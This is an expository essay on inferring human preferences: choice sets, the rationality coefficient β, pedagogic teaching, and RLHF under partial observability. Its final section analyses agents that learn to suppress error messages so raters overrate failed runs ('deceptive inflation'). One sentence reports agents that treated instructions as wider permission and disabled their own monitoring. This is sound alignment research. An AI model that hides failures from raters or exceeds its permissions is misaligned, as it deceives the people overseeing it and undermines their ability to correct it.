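In class B3, the person's demonstration can be the worst option in the robot's set. This can't happen in the other classes, as long as the person had at least two options that weren't equally good. In A1, A2 and A3, the demonstration is the best option in the robot's set. In B2, the robot's set contains everything the person could have done, including whatever they rejected, so something in it is worse than the demonstration. In B3, the robot's set may leave out all of those worse options and include better ones the person never had. The robot then treats the demonstration as evidence that it is better than each of the other options, when it is worse than all of them.

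In one of Freedman and colleagues' grid examples, the person has two bad routes and picks the one that crosses slightly less lava. A B2 robot compares this choice with both routes and several better ones. It correctly infers that the person dislikes lava, but wrongly infers that they enjoy taking a long time, because other routes were shorter and crossed just as much lava. In the B3 example, the person's route is the longest in the robot's set and crosses the most lava, so the robot infers that the person wants to spend as long as possible in lava.

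The last two rows of the table show the same effect with coffee. Both robots wrongly assume that the person could have spilled less than they did, but only the B2 robot also accounts for the option of emptying the cup. Leaving that option out lowers the belief in "keep upright" from 0.08 to about 0.02. The empty cup was the only option in the set that was worse than the demonstration for someone who wanted the coffee, and the only one that was better for someone who wanted it gone. Without it, spilling three quarters looks like an attempt to spill as much as possible, and the likelihood of the demonstration under "spill" rises from 20% to 72%.

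The person has two options. The B3 robot assumes four and the B2 robot assumes five, so the B3 robot is closer by a simple count. After five identical demonstrations, the B3 robot would think the chance that the person wants the coffee is about seven in a billion, compared with four in a million for the B2 robot.

A smaller set can therefore be better or worse than a larger one, depending on which options are missing. If the B2 robot had dropped the three options that were better than the demonstration, it would have had the true set and a belief of 0.78.

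### What one more option does to a belief

A little algebra on the Boltzmann formula shows why. If the robot adds an option x to the set C, the likelihood of the demonstration c under any candidate reward r becomes

P(c | r, C ∪ {x}) = P(c | r, C) · (1 − P(x | r, C ∪ {x}))

Each candidate reward loses the share of its probability that it would have given to the new option x. This loss is large if x is attractive under that candidate and almost zero if x is terrible. Adding an option that the person would have rejected therefore lowers the probability of false rewards, while adding one that they would have preferred but never had lowers the probability of the true reward.

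This also explains why the two papers report opposite findings about confidence. Overestimating people made robots overconfident in Jonnavittula and Losey's work, but on Freedman and colleagues' grids the robot's entropy was on average 0.256 higher than the ideal learner's in A2 and 0.256 lower in A1. Both findings can be right because the factor in brackets is always 0 or 1 only when β is infinite, as in the proofs. At a finite β it can be anything in between, and it can reduce the leading candidate's weight more than the others'.

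Two additions to the clumsy person's true set show both effects. Adding a spill of 50% cuts the likelihood under "keep upright" by 73% and the likelihood under "spill" by only 6%, so the two candidates become equally likely and the entropy rises from 0.77 bits to 1 bit. Adding a spill of 0% instead cuts the likelihood under "keep upright" by 97%. The robot's belief in "keep upright" falls to 0.09, and the entropy falls to 0.45 bits because the robot is fairly sure of the wrong answer. Whether an overestimate makes a robot too confident therefore depends on β, the candidate rewards and the options added, and the two papers differed in all three.

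### The same formula in economics

Economists have used this formula, which they call the multinomial logit model, since the 1970s to infer the preferences of shoppers and commuters from their choices. They have the same trouble when they can't see which options people had, but they have much more data. *A Survey of Preference Estimation with Unobserved Choice Set Heterogeneity* (Crawford, Griffith and Iaria, 2020) derives a correction term for options that the researcher wrongly adds. This term is the same factor as above, the probability that a person offered the researcher's set would have picked an option they really had. The smaller this probability, the larger the bias is likely to be.

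They measured the bias by simulating 1,000 people who each chose ten times from at most five products, then estimating how much people valued one product feature as if everyone had all five products. When 10% of people lacked one product at random, the estimate was 11% too low. When half of them did, it was 36% too low, and when 30% of people had only two of the five products, it was 57% too low. When 10% of people lacked the product they would have liked best by a wide margin, the estimate was 37% too low, compared with 11% for a random product. As with the difference between A2 and B2, adding an option does the most damage when the person would have wanted it.

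In this literature, leaving options out is much safer than including ones the person never considered. Daniel McFadden proved in 1978 that a researcher can estimate the model correctly from only part of each person's true choice set, as long as the method of picking that part doesn't favour any of the options in it. Guevara (2026), in *Consistent estimation in logit models using historical choices as practical consideration set*, tested both kinds of mistake on 1,000 simulated people who each considered ten options out of 100. Assuming they had considered all 100 made the estimated trade-off between two features 32% too high, compared with an error of 0.77% when using the true sets.

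Guevara then tried sets built only from what each person had chosen before, which is close to the wait-and-see approach that Jonnavittula and Losey reject. With five past choices per person, the error in the trade-off was 4.6%, too small to distinguish from chance. But the estimated preferences were far too weak, with a coefficient of 0.185 where the true value was 0.5. A robot in this position would weigh the features correctly against each other but treat the person as noisier than they are, which is the cautious kind of error Jonnavittula and Losey hope for. The method worked because each person's options stayed the same and all 1,000 people shared the same preferences, which let Guevara pool their few choices. When the options changed from one choice to the next, the error with five past choices was −13%.

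Getting the trade-offs right and the noise wrong may be the best outcome available. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that a robot using the Boltzmann model of a person can have the wrong β and still rank courses of action correctly, but that the model tolerates no other mistake. The theorem concerns people acting over many steps rather than making single choices from a list, so it doesn't cover Guevara's case directly, but it gives no support to the hope that a slightly wrong choice set will do no harm.

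Real choice sets seem to be small. *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (2021) examined the deductibles that households chose for car collision insurance and found that the choices of more than three in four households made sense only if their choice sets were limited. A robot that assumed these people had weighed every deductible would have overestimated what most of them considered. This is the harmful kind of overestimate, because they missed an option they should have preferred. If robot users were like these households, they would be well past the 30% at which the grid results stop favouring a large set.

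### Which options to leave out

The two papers agree about the harm in the B2 row. When an AI assumes that a person had a better option than they did, it mistakes their limitations for preferences. This happens to both Freedman and colleagues' shopper with the flashy peanuts and Jonnavittula and Losey's coffee drinker. The papers differ over what happens when a designer makes the set of options smaller. In Jonnavittula and Losey's proofs, the smaller set contains only things the person could have done, so the true reward isn't ruled out. Freedman and colleagues worry that a designer trying to make the set smaller will remove the wrong options. A larger set is more likely to contain everything the person could do, which makes B3 less likely.

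The method Jonnavittula and Losey propose does better than their definition of underestimating requires. It adds noisier and lazier versions of the demonstration, and most of these should be worse than what the person did, because the person was trying. The robot's list of options therefore includes the bad ones whose absence makes B3 so harmful, and it usually leaves out the much better ones that cause the trouble in B2. Freedman and colleagues' advice is more useful for a designer who lists the options before seeing the person do anything and doesn't know which ones the person can't carry out.

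The protection fails if doing less would have gone better. Suppose the person overcorrects with the joystick and spills 75% of the coffee, when a smaller version of the same motion would have spilled only 50%. The person doesn't know this and never considers the smaller motion. A robot that compares these two motions has the right number of options, but its belief in "keep upright" is only 0.22, because its two options form a small B3 set. A designer could guard against this by always including an option plainly worse than the demonstration, though choosing that option raises the same difficulty as choosing Kim and colleagues' baseline.

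Economists have found another weakness in sets built this way. In their 2020 survey, Crawford and colleagues proposed using a person's past choices as a safe part of their true choice set. Crawford, Griffith and Iaria (2022), in *Correction for Crawford, Griffith and Iaria (2021)*, then withdrew the claim that any such part would work. McFadden's result holds if the researcher fixes the smaller set in advance or draws it at random, but in general it fails if the set depends on which option the person chose. Jonnavittula and Losey's sets depend on the demonstration by design, so McFadden's theorem can't be cited to support them. The damage may be small, since the survey's simulations showed little bias from the same fault, and a robot with five demonstrations has bigger problems than a bias that would only show up with more data.

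A "larger" set of alternatives can mean something different in other methods. *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (Sagheb and Losey, 2025) surrounds each demonstrated action with nearby actions that the person might have meant, and lets the robot imitate whichever of them gives the simplest overall behaviour. It recommends a wide radius for inexperienced teachers and a narrow one for experts. A wider radius expresses less faith in the teacher, so this recommendation differs from Freedman and colleagues' advice despite the resemblance. The options in a Boltzmann choice set are things the person turned down, so widening that set credits them with having rejected more.

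More recent evidence also suggests that robots need bad examples to compare with good ones. In *The Right Kind of Wrong*, Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj (2026) used learned reward models, which score how well a robot is doing from video, to improve a robot arm's behaviour on three tasks. With a general-purpose reward model, the arm succeeded in 40% of trials on average. After the researchers adapted the model to the tasks using successes and deliberately collected failures, the average rose to between 60% and 73.3%, depending on where the failures came from. The general model's effect was worst on a cup-stacking task, where it gave about half the maximum score before any cup had moved, and training on its scores cut the arm's success rate from 45% to 5%. The adapted models also saw successful examples from the same tasks, so the gain can't be attributed entirely to the failures. Each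 failure also came with a grade, which a robot lacks when it has to assume that a person could have done something worse and chose not to.

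## Noise in feedback and the intention to teach

A robot that knows which options a person had must still decide how much to trust the person's choice. In the Boltzmann model, the rationality coefficient β represents that trust. Ghosal and colleagues advise designers who can't measure β to "err on the side of underestimation". Their advice concerns robots that infer a reward and then act on it, and it works best when the robot loses little by hesitating. When a designer uses the learned reward to train a language model, underestimating β can have the opposite effect.

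### What one mistaken choice does

Suppose a robot shows a person two motions, one ending with a full cup and one with an empty cup, and asks which is better. Of the two candidate rewards, one gives 1 to the full cup and 0 to the empty one, and the other reverses these values. The person picks the full cup with probability e^β/(e^β + 1) under the first reward and 1/(e^β + 1) under the second. The first probability is e^β times the second, so each choice shifts the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds between the two rewards) by β.

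If someone who wants a full cup presses the wrong button once, a robot that began at even odds gives the true reward a probability of 0.27 if it assumes a β of 1, and 0.007 if it assumes a β of 5. One correct choice returns the robot to even odds in both cases, because each choice shifts the log-odds by β. After n correct choices and m mistaken ones, the log-odds of the true reward are β(n − m), so the robot favours the reward that more choices support, whatever β it assumes. With a lower β, it becomes confident more slowly, whether it is right or wrong.

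An error in β therefore does harm here only if the robot behaves differently when it is less sure. Suppose the person's true β is 1, so they choose correctly 73% of the time, and the robot sees five choices. It can act on the more probable reward, which loses 1 unit if that reward is the wrong one, or it can leave the cup on the table at a small fixed loss. It does whichever it expects to lose less by. Its average regret is then:

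| β the robot assumes | Regret if leaving the cup loses 0.2 | Regret if leaving the cup loses 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.200 | 0.020 |
| 1 (the truth) | 0.098 | 0.017 |
| 5 | 0.124 | 0.124 |

The robot that assumes 5 acts on any majority, and the majority of five choices is wrong 12% of the time. The robot that assumes 0.2 is never more than 73% sure, so it always leaves the cup. That is nearly ideal if leaving the cup loses 0.02, but if it loses 0.2, this robot does worse than the one that assumes 5. Ghosal and colleagues' advice therefore depends on having a fallback that loses little, as Jonnavittula and Losey's did.

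A designer can also limit the damage from a single mistake without lowering β. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a model in which people follow the Boltzmann formula 90% of the time and choose completely at random otherwise. With two options, the less likely choice has a probability of at least 5%, so no single choice can shift the odds by more than a factor of 19. After one mistake, a robot with a β of 5 would give the truth a probability of 0.056 instead of 0.007.

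### Three propositions about β

Ghosal and colleagues support their advice with three propositions. The first is that if a person always picks the best option, the true reward is a maximum-likelihood estimate whatever β the robot assumes, meaning that no other candidate reward makes the person's choice more probable. If so, underestimating a perfect teacher does no harm, at least to which reward the robot ranks first.

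The published proof leaves out a condition. Suppose one candidate reward gives the full cup 1 and the empty cup 0, while another gives them 0.6 and 0.4. If the second is true, a person who chooses perfectly picks the full cup, but at a β of 5 that choice has a likelihood of 99% under the first candidate and 73% under the second. The likelihood is lower under the true reward because its values are closer together. The proposition holds if every candidate assigns the same set of numbers in a different order, as the two opposite rewards do. In general, a perfect choice always has a likelihood under the true reward of at least one divided by the number of options, so it never favors a reward that values all options equally over the true one.

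According to the second proposition, the robot's confidence, measured by entropy, increases with β. The proof compares a β of 0, where the robot ignores the choice and keeps its prior, with the limit as β grows indefinitely, where it keeps only the rewards that rank the choice first. Between these extremes, confidence can fall as β increases. With the two candidate rewards that both rank a full cup first, the robot starts at even odds, gives the wide-margin reward a 58% probability at a β of 5, and returns to almost exactly even odds by a β of 50.

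The third proposition is the strongest argument against a high β. If the person's choice is worth d less than the best option under the true reward, the likelihood of that choice is at most exp(−βd). This bound comes from dropping every option except the best from the denominator of the Boltzmann formula, which can only make the fraction larger. The bound falls exponentially as β rises, so the likelihood of the choice under the true reward must eventually fall too.

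For near misses, however, the ceiling is high and the likelihood may rise before it falls. If three options are worth 1, 0.9 and 0 and the person picks the second, the likelihood of that choice is 33% at a β of 0, 41% at 3 and 12% at 20. A moderate overestimate of β does little harm when the teacher's mistakes are small. Large mistakes are dangerous because a robot with a high β can explain them only by revising its estimate of what the person wants.

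### Demonstrations, comparisons and stop commands

Ghosal and colleagues tested their advice on a 10-by-10 grid with tiles of four colours and a reward that assigned a number to each colour. Each robot considered 1,000 candidate rewards and received five pieces of feedback of a single type, which could be demonstrations, comparisons between two routes, or commands to stop partway along a route. One robot always assumed a β of 1, another used a β that the researchers had fitted to the simulated person's feedback on known rewards, and a third used the true value.

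When the simulated person was much noisier than a β of 1 implies, the default robot did much worse than the others. When the person was more reliable than that, its regret stayed close to theirs. The fitted robot nearly matched the one that knew the truth. Underestimating the person's reliability did increase the squared error in the default robot's learned reward numbers, even where its regret was no higher. It still chose similar routes because different reward functions can lead to the same behaviour.

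A low guess can do more harm when the robot also uses β to decide what to ask. In one simulation, the person's true β was 0.1 for demonstrations, 1 for stop commands and 10 for comparisons. A robot that assumed β was 1 for all three underestimated how much it could learn from comparisons, and its results improved considerably when it used the correct values to choose its questions. Even when people are equally noisy in every type of feedback, comparisons are more informative at low β and demonstrations at high β. A noisy demonstrator picks from a huge set of options, many of which reveal little about the reward, whereas the robot can choose two informative options for a comparison.

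In the user study, seven people aged 21 to 58 each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five assigned rewards. To make demonstrating hard, the researchers had the grid advance six steps a second and the marker keep sliding in its last direction if the person didn't press a key in time. Compared with a default of 1, a fitted β improved what the robot learned from demonstrations (p = 0.02). The improvement was clearest when the robot chose between demonstrations and comparisons (p = 0.0001). Fitting β made no detectable difference for comparisons alone (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly.

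Those results come from seven people who did five trials each, so they are weaker evidence than 35 independent trials would be. They also show the value of knowing β, rather than of guessing it low. The direct evidence for guessing low comes from simulations. In one simulation with short-sighted people, lowering the default β from 1 to 0.5 brought the robot's performance closer to that of a robot using a fitted β, while raising it to 5 made performance worse.

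### Mistakes that a lower β does not fix

The Boltzmann model treats mistakes as noise, but people also make systematic errors. Ghosal and colleagues simulated three kinds: short-sightedness, attention to only the most intense moments, and optimism about how likely good outcomes are. Fitting β helped with the first two. When a simulated person had both of these biases, the average regret was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with a fitted β, and 0.05 for a robot with a perfect model of the biases.

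With optimism, the fitted β did no better than the default, and regret rose as the bias grew stronger towards either optimism or pessimism. The best-fitting β varied from one reward to another, so a value fitted on known rewards did not carry over to the unknown one. When the bias was extreme, all the candidate rewards fitted the person's behaviour about equally badly. Extremely short-sighted behaviour did match the Boltzmann model closely, but it did so under almost every candidate reward, so the robot still couldn't tell which was true.

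*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) found that a wrong assumption about irrationality did more damage than the irrationality itself. The robot always assumed that the person was Boltzmann-rational with a β of 10. In one example, a person who looks at most four steps ahead walks to a reward at the bottom of a grid because the one at the top is too far away to consider. The robot concludes that the bottom reward can't be much smaller than the top one. With a lower β, it would draw the same conclusion with less confidence.

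The same limit appears in language models. Horter and colleagues trained reward models on simulated labels, three quarters of which favoured an answer that reflected a cognitive bias. They then trained language models on those rewards and tested them on 2,900 held-out prompts. With every fixed β they tried, from 0.1 to 1, the model answered correctly only about 1.7% of the time. The reason is probably the same as in the cup example, where β(n − m) is negative for every positive β if most choices point the wrong way.

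They did much better by lowering β only for comparisons in which another language model judged the preferred answer to be biased. Accuracy rose to 67.6%, up from 42.4% before any of this training. The improvement depended on how well the judge recognised each bias. For the four kinds of bias where the judge was right less than 55% of the time, the gain was at most one percentage point. Lowering β equally for all comparisons achieved nothing, so the designer needs a judge that can tell which preferred answers are biased.

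### Where the direction reverses

In RLHF, designers use the inferred reward to train a model, usually with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) sets out the two standard formulas. One is the Boltzmann model for two answers, with β set to 1. The other gives the best policy under the penalty by multiplying the starting model's probability for each answer y by exp(r(y)/λ) and rescaling, where λ is the strength of the penalty.

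The following derivation combines them. Let β be the raters' true coefficient, Δr the true difference in reward between two answers, p the share of raters who prefer the first answer, and π₀ the starting model. Hats mark what the designer assumes or learns, so β̂ is the coefficient the designer assumes.

1. The comparisons determine only a product: β · Δr = ln(p / (1 − p)).
2. The designer therefore learns the difference Δr̂ = (β / β̂) · Δr.
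3. The trained policy is π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r̂(y) / λ) = π₀(y) · exp(β · r(y) / (β̂ · λ)).

If the designer assumes twice the true β, the learned reward shrinks by half, and the policy is the same as if the penalty had doubled. Overestimating the raters therefore keeps the trained model closer to where it started, while underestimating them lets it move further away.

Suppose the starting model gives two answers equally often, the true β is 1, the better answer is worth 1 more, and λ is 0.5. If the designer assumes the correct β, the trained model gives the better answer 88% of the time. That falls to 60% if the designer assumes a β of 5, and rises above 99.99% if the designer assumes 0.2. If the raters consistently preferred the worse answer by the same margin, these percentages would apply to the worse answer, so assuming a β of 0.2 would make the model give the worse answer almost every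 time.

The direction reverses because nothing fixes the size of a learned reward. The cup's candidate rewards ran from 0 to 1, and Ghosal and colleagues scaled all of theirs to the same length, so a robot couldn't explain consistent choices by making the reward larger, but a neural reward model can. A single β shared by all comparisons then only sets the units of the reward, which is also why *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that nobody can identify β without a known reward to calibrate it against. A designer who tunes λ by looking at the trained model's behaviour will cancel the error without noticing, so the reversal matters when λ stays fixed. Tuning λ doesn't cancel the error in a β that varies between comparisons, because such a β changes how much each comparison counts relative to the others.

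Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, reaches the same conclusion for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The comparisons identify only the ratio of the penalty to the raters' noise, which is λ · β in the notation above. (Confusingly, papers on DPO call this whole ratio β.)

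His experiments also show that training may stop before it reaches the point the derivation describes. In theory, a smaller ratio lets the model move further from its starting point. But the ratio also multiplies the size of each training update, so when Kruzhilov made it very small, a small Qwen3 language model barely moved. Its distance from the starting model was greatest, at 0.83 per token, with a ratio of 0.002, and was 0.54 with a ratio of 0.01. A designer who severely underestimates raters and changes nothing else may therefore get a model that has learned almost nothing.

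### When a person acts in order to teach

Milli and Dragan asked whether a robot inferring a reward should assume people are trying to teach it. Their literal robot assumes the person acts only to get a high reward. Their pedagogic robot assumes the person chooses whatever would best inform a literal robot.

In the grass example, someone who takes the pavement leaves the literal robot two-thirds sure that grass is forbidden and the pedagogic robot certain of it. One way to compare the robots is to take the probability each gives to the truth, subtract it from 1 and square the result, so that 0 is perfect. Averaged over the two possibilities, grass allowed and grass forbidden, the errors are:

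| | Literal person | Pedagogic person |
|---|---|---|
| Literal robot | 0.167 | 0.056 |
| Pedagogic robot | 0.250 | 0 |

The pedagogic robot does best with a teacher and worst with a literal person, who is simply walking to the goal. If a literal person happens to take the pavement when grass is also allowed, the robot wrongly concludes that grass is not allowed.

Milli and Dragan prove that this ranking holds in any game where the person and the robot share the same payoff. Write H₀ and H₁ for the literal and pedagogic person, R₀ and R₁ for the literal and pedagogic robot, and U for the payoff. Then

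U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The first inequality holds because R₁ is by definition the best response to H₁. The second holds because a pedagogic person, in adapting to the literal robot, does at least as well with it as a literal person would. The person doesn't have to teach perfectly, as long as their teaching doesn't lower the payoff. The third holds because R₀ is the best response to H₀. So treating a teacher as literal never gives a lower payoff than treating a literal person as a teacher.

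If each robot guesses the more probable answer about the grass, both are right every time with a teacher and 75% of the time with a literal person, so the choice between them doesn't affect the payoff.

A more serious limit is that the theorem compares two mismatched pairs, each with a different person, but a designer has to choose one robot for a mixed population. In the grass example, assuming that people teach reduces the error by 0.056 with a teacher and increases it by 0.083 with a literal person. The pedagogic robot is therefore better on average if more than 60% of people teach. The theorem doesn't fix this threshold, and in another game, treating a teacher as literal could add far more error than treating a literal person as a teacher. To know which robot is safer, a designer needs to know how many people teach and how closely they follow the model of teaching.

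### Sixty people on a grid

Milli and Dragan examined this with data from an earlier experiment by Ho and colleagues, who recruited 60 people through the online marketplace Mechanical Turk. Each person moved through grids with a goal worth 10 points and tiles of three colours. Each colour was either safe or lost them 2 points, so there were eight possible reward functions. One group earned money only for their own points. The other group was told that someone would watch their demonstration and then play on a different grid, and that they would also earn a bonus for that person's points. People in the teaching group more often visited several safe colours and looped over safe tiles.

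As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot identified the reward less accurately with literal people than the literal robot did with teachers, a statistically significant difference. The literal robot was also slightly more accurate than the pedagogic robot with people who were trying to teach, but that difference was not significant, so it doesn't show that literal reading is better with teachers. Still, the expected advantage of assuming teaching did not appear with these people, although it did when Milli and Dragan simulated teachers who followed the model exactly.

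One explanation is that people asked to teach don't always do so. The literal model fit 89.7% of the people in the literal group better than the pedagogic model did, but the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0% of the teaching group. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population in which 70% taught and the rest acted literally, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. This explains only part of the result, because at 90% the pedagogic robot would still have been more accurate than the literal one. Real teachers must also have departed from the model in ways that nobody has identified.

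Simulations with artificial teachers give more support to the pedagogic assumption. *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (2022) found that a learner resolves ambiguity better when it takes the intention to teach into account, especially if it sees few demonstrations. But the researchers programmed both the teachers and the learners, so the teaching matched the learners' assumptions.

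A learner could also look for signs of teaching before assuming it. In *Pedagogical Demonstrations and Pragmatic Learning in Artificial Tutor-Learner Interactions* (2022), purple balls are the most common, so a tutor who picked without thinking would often pick purple. If the tutor picks them less often than expected five times in a row, the learner infers that the tutor is avoiding them deliberately and that purple balls don't help with any goal. A rule like this keeps the learner from mistaking a single chance detour for teaching, though a tutor who just disliked purple would also trigger it.

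### Why a better prediction can give a worse inference

Milli and Dragan found that giving the pedagogic robot a more accurate model of teachers did not make it identify rewards more accurately. The new model, a mixture of the literal and pedagogic models, predicted what the teaching group did far better than either model alone. Mixing even 1% of one model into the other greatly improved the predictions, probably because each pure model treats some of the things people did as almost impossible.

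A model predicts well if it gives high probability to what people do. Its inferences about what they want depend on the ratio between the probabilities of a behaviour under different rewards. If people pause or turn around equally often whatever they want, predicting how often they do so more accurately doesn't change the model's inferences.

Milli and Dragan prove that inference can even get worse, using an example with two possible objectives and three behaviours. One behaviour occurs only under the first objective, another only under the second, and the third occurs under both. In their nine observations, the ambiguous behaviour occurs once under the first objective and twice under the second. One model predicts it a third of the time under either objective, which matches the data exactly. The other predicts it a third of the time under the first objective and two thirds under the second.

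The accurate model gives the observed behaviour four times the probability that the inaccurate one does. But because it treats the ambiguous behaviour as equally likely under both objectives, it assigns the three ambiguous cases' true objectives a combined probability of (1/2)³, or 0.125. The inaccurate model leans towards the second objective and gets (1/3)(2/3)², or 0.148. (The paper prints an exponent of 3 in place of the 2, which would reverse the result.)

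The inaccurate model does better because its error offsets an error in the prior. Both models give the two objectives equal prior probability, although the second is twice as common in the data. With the right prior, the accurate model would also reach 0.148, and the inaccurate one would drop to 0.128. As with Freedman and colleagues' choice sets, two mistakes can cancel, and correcting only one can leave the robot worse off. A designer should therefore test a model of people on how well the robot recovers known rewards when using it, as well as on how well the model predicts behaviour.

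### Reading intentions into instructions

Language models face a similar choice when they interpret instructions. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) gave three models a building task with two kinds of speaker. One left out details that a listener could fill in from context, and the other meant her words literally. When the first speaker's instructions were incomplete, GPT filled in the missing details from context 98% of the time, Claude 92.4% and Gemini 88.8%. With the literal speaker, the models received feedback suggesting that such guesses were likely to be wrong. Claude still made them 92.4% of the time, GPT 79% and Gemini 70%. All three models were almost always right when the instructions were complete, so the difficulty was in deciding how much the speaker had left unsaid.

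In October 2026, OpenAI described agents that, outside such tests, had read routine instructions as wider permission than anyone had given (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026).

Yet language models also make the opposite mistake of reading people too literally. *PILAPS* (2026), a test of how well models understand implied meaning in English and Chinese, found that overly literal readings were the most common type of error in 31 of 32 combinations of model and language. They made up more than 84% of the errors on indirect speech and irony in its constructed examples. In longer dialogues, they made up a larger share of the models' errors than of people's. These figures are shares of errors, so they don't show how often models misunderstand. But they suggest that a general instruction to read people more literally would make a common mistake more common,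 even if it kept agents from assuming permission they hadn't been given.

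## What the overseer can and cannot see

A person who rates an AI's work has to decide what the work achieved before deciding how good it was. Lang and colleagues studied what happens when people misjudge what the work achieved because they saw only some of what the AI did. Standard RLHF treats each rating as a judgment of what actually happened. This often overestimates what the person saw, since chatbots read web pages that their users never open, and coding assistants do much of their work in the background.

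### Rating a clean log

A simplified version of Lang and colleagues' installation example shows how this goes wrong. An agent can try to install a program on someone's computer. A success is worth +4 to the owner, a failure −6, and leaving the computer alone 0. Half of all attempts succeed, so an attempt is worth −1 on average and the agent shouldn't try.

The person rating the agent reads a log of the commands it ran. A failed installation adds an error message to the log, unless the agent suppressed errors, and a successful one adds nothing. If the log contains an install command and no error, the rater can't tell a success from a hidden failure. If they think the probability of success in that case is 0.9, they rate the run at 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × (−6) = +3. An agent that always suppresses errors gets this rating on every run, including the half that fail.

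Lang and colleagues call this the observed return. If s is what happened, o(s) is what the person saw, G is the true return and B is the person's belief about what happened given what they saw, then

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o(s)) · G(s′), where the sum runs over everything that could have happened

When the observed return is higher than the true one, the difference is the overestimation error, and when it is lower, the difference is the underestimation error. (These are the rater's errors about the agent's work, not the AI's errors about the rater.)

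| What happened | What the log shows | True return | Observed return | Rater's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attempt | No install command | 0 | 0 | None |
| Success | Clean | +4 | +3 | Underestimates by 1 |
| Failure, error shown | Error message | −6 | −6 | None |
| Failure, error hidden | Clean | −6 | +3 | Overestimates by 9 |

People in RLHF usually compare two runs instead of scoring each one. Lang and colleagues prove that standard RLHF still recovers the observed return, up to a constant that doesn't affect behaviour, if it has unlimited comparisons and the same events always produce the same observations. They add that direct preference optimization has the same problem. Training therefore favours the agent that hides its errors, which averages +3, over an agent that leaves the computer alone, which gets 0.

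If the rater assigns probability q to success after seeing a clean log, the rating is 4q − 6(1 − q), or 10q − 6. Hiding errors improves the rating whenever q is above 0.6.

A rater may have good reason to believe 0.9. If the agent suppressed errors in one attempt out of nine, 90% of clean logs would come from successes. The belief becomes false as training makes the agent suppress errors more often. Once the agent hides every failure, only half of clean logs come from successes, and a rater who knew this would give them −1, the true average. Lang and colleagues show that, in general, the observed and true returns agree on average if the person knows exactly how the agent behaves and reasons perfectly about it, a case they call unrealistic.

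### Looking better and paying to look good

The hiding agent exhibits what Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation. An agent does this, compared with a reference agent, if its average overestimation error and average observed return are both higher. In other words, it looks better partly because people overrate its work. The definition doesn't require the agent to intend anything.

The other failure is overjustification, in which an agent reduces the underestimation error by making its good work more visible, but achieves a lower true return as a result. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who has an hour a week with an adviser. The student could explain the past week's work in 15 minutes and use the rest of the hour to plan what to do next, but instead spends the whole hour explaining. The adviser ends up better informed about the work, but no planning gets done.

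Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of these failures must occur under certain conditions. The same events must always produce the same observations. The trained agent must be the best possible by observed return but not by true return, and the agent they compare it with must be the best by true return but not by observed return. The proof needs only one identity. If J is an agent's average true return, J_obs its average observed return, and E⁺ and E⁻ its average overestimation and underestimation errors, then

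J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻

The trained agent has a higher J_obs than the ideal agent and a lower J, so its E⁺ − E⁻ must be larger. Either its E⁺ is higher, which with the higher J_obs is deceptive inflation, or its E⁻ is lower, which with the lower J is overjustification. The hiding agent has a J of −1, an E⁺ of 4.5 and an E⁻ of 0.5, which gives a J_obs of +3.

One might hope that a more sceptical rater would solve the problem, and in the simplified example any q below 0.6 does. But another of Lang and colleagues' examples has no right amount of scepticism. An agent has installed the programming language Python and can now add a package called NumPy. Success is worth 5 and failure −1, and half of attempts succeed. A quiet installation logs only errors, so a quiet success leaves the same log as not trying. The agent can also produce a detailed log that proves the success, but the person dislikes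 reading it, which takes 1 off the value. The average returns are:

| What the agent does | True return | Observed return if the rater thinks a quiet log means success with probability 0.9 | Observed return if that probability is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skips NumPy | 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Installs quietly | 2 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| Installs with a detailed log | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Installing NumPy quietly is best for the person, but it never gets the best ratings, because skipping NumPy always leaves a quiet log and never risks a visible failure. This holds however much the rater trusts the agent. Training with a trusting rater produces an agent that does nothing and gets the credit, which is both deceptive inflation and overjustification, whereas training with a sceptical rater produces an agent that produces detailed logs. The switch comes at a probability of 0.3. Lang and colleagues trained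 agents on the choices of a simulated rater, varying the rater's trust and dislike of detailed logs, and the agents switched where the theory predicted in all but four cases.

These examples are deliberately tiny, and real people don't calculate expected returns. Lang and colleagues argue that this makes their model optimistic, since they expect real raters to cause problems at least as bad. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) cites experiments in which real raters were misled. In one, people rewarded a simulated robot hand for appearing to grasp a ball.

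### Crediting the rating to what the person believed

If the designer knows what the person believed, the AI can treat each rating as a judgment of what the person believed had happened. It looks for a reward function under which the returns the person expected, given what they saw, explain their ratings. It then trains the agent on the actual returns under that function.

This works in the installation example. Let x be the value of a success and y the value of a failure. The AI learns from logs with visible errors that y is −6. It also knows that a clean log gets +3 and that the rater was 90% sure of success, so 0.9x + 0.1y = 3, which gives x = 4. It can then work out that hiding errors is worth −1 on average, however good the logs look.

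But suppose the agent hid its errors from the start, so that the rater never saw a failure. The AI then has only the equation 0.9x + 0.1y = 3. The true values fit it, but so do the pairs x = 3, y = 3 and x = 2, y = 12. An AI that settled on the last pair would try to make installations fail. More ratings of clean logs can't help, because each gives the same equation.

Lang and colleagues give the exact condition for when this happens. If a change to the true return function averages to zero under the person's beliefs, whatever they see, the person would give the same feedback with or without it. They use "ambiguity" to mean the set of all such changes that some reward function could produce. If the ambiguity contains only zero, feedback determines the true return up to a constant. Otherwise the AI needs a further assumption to choose between return functions that fit the feedback equally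 well.

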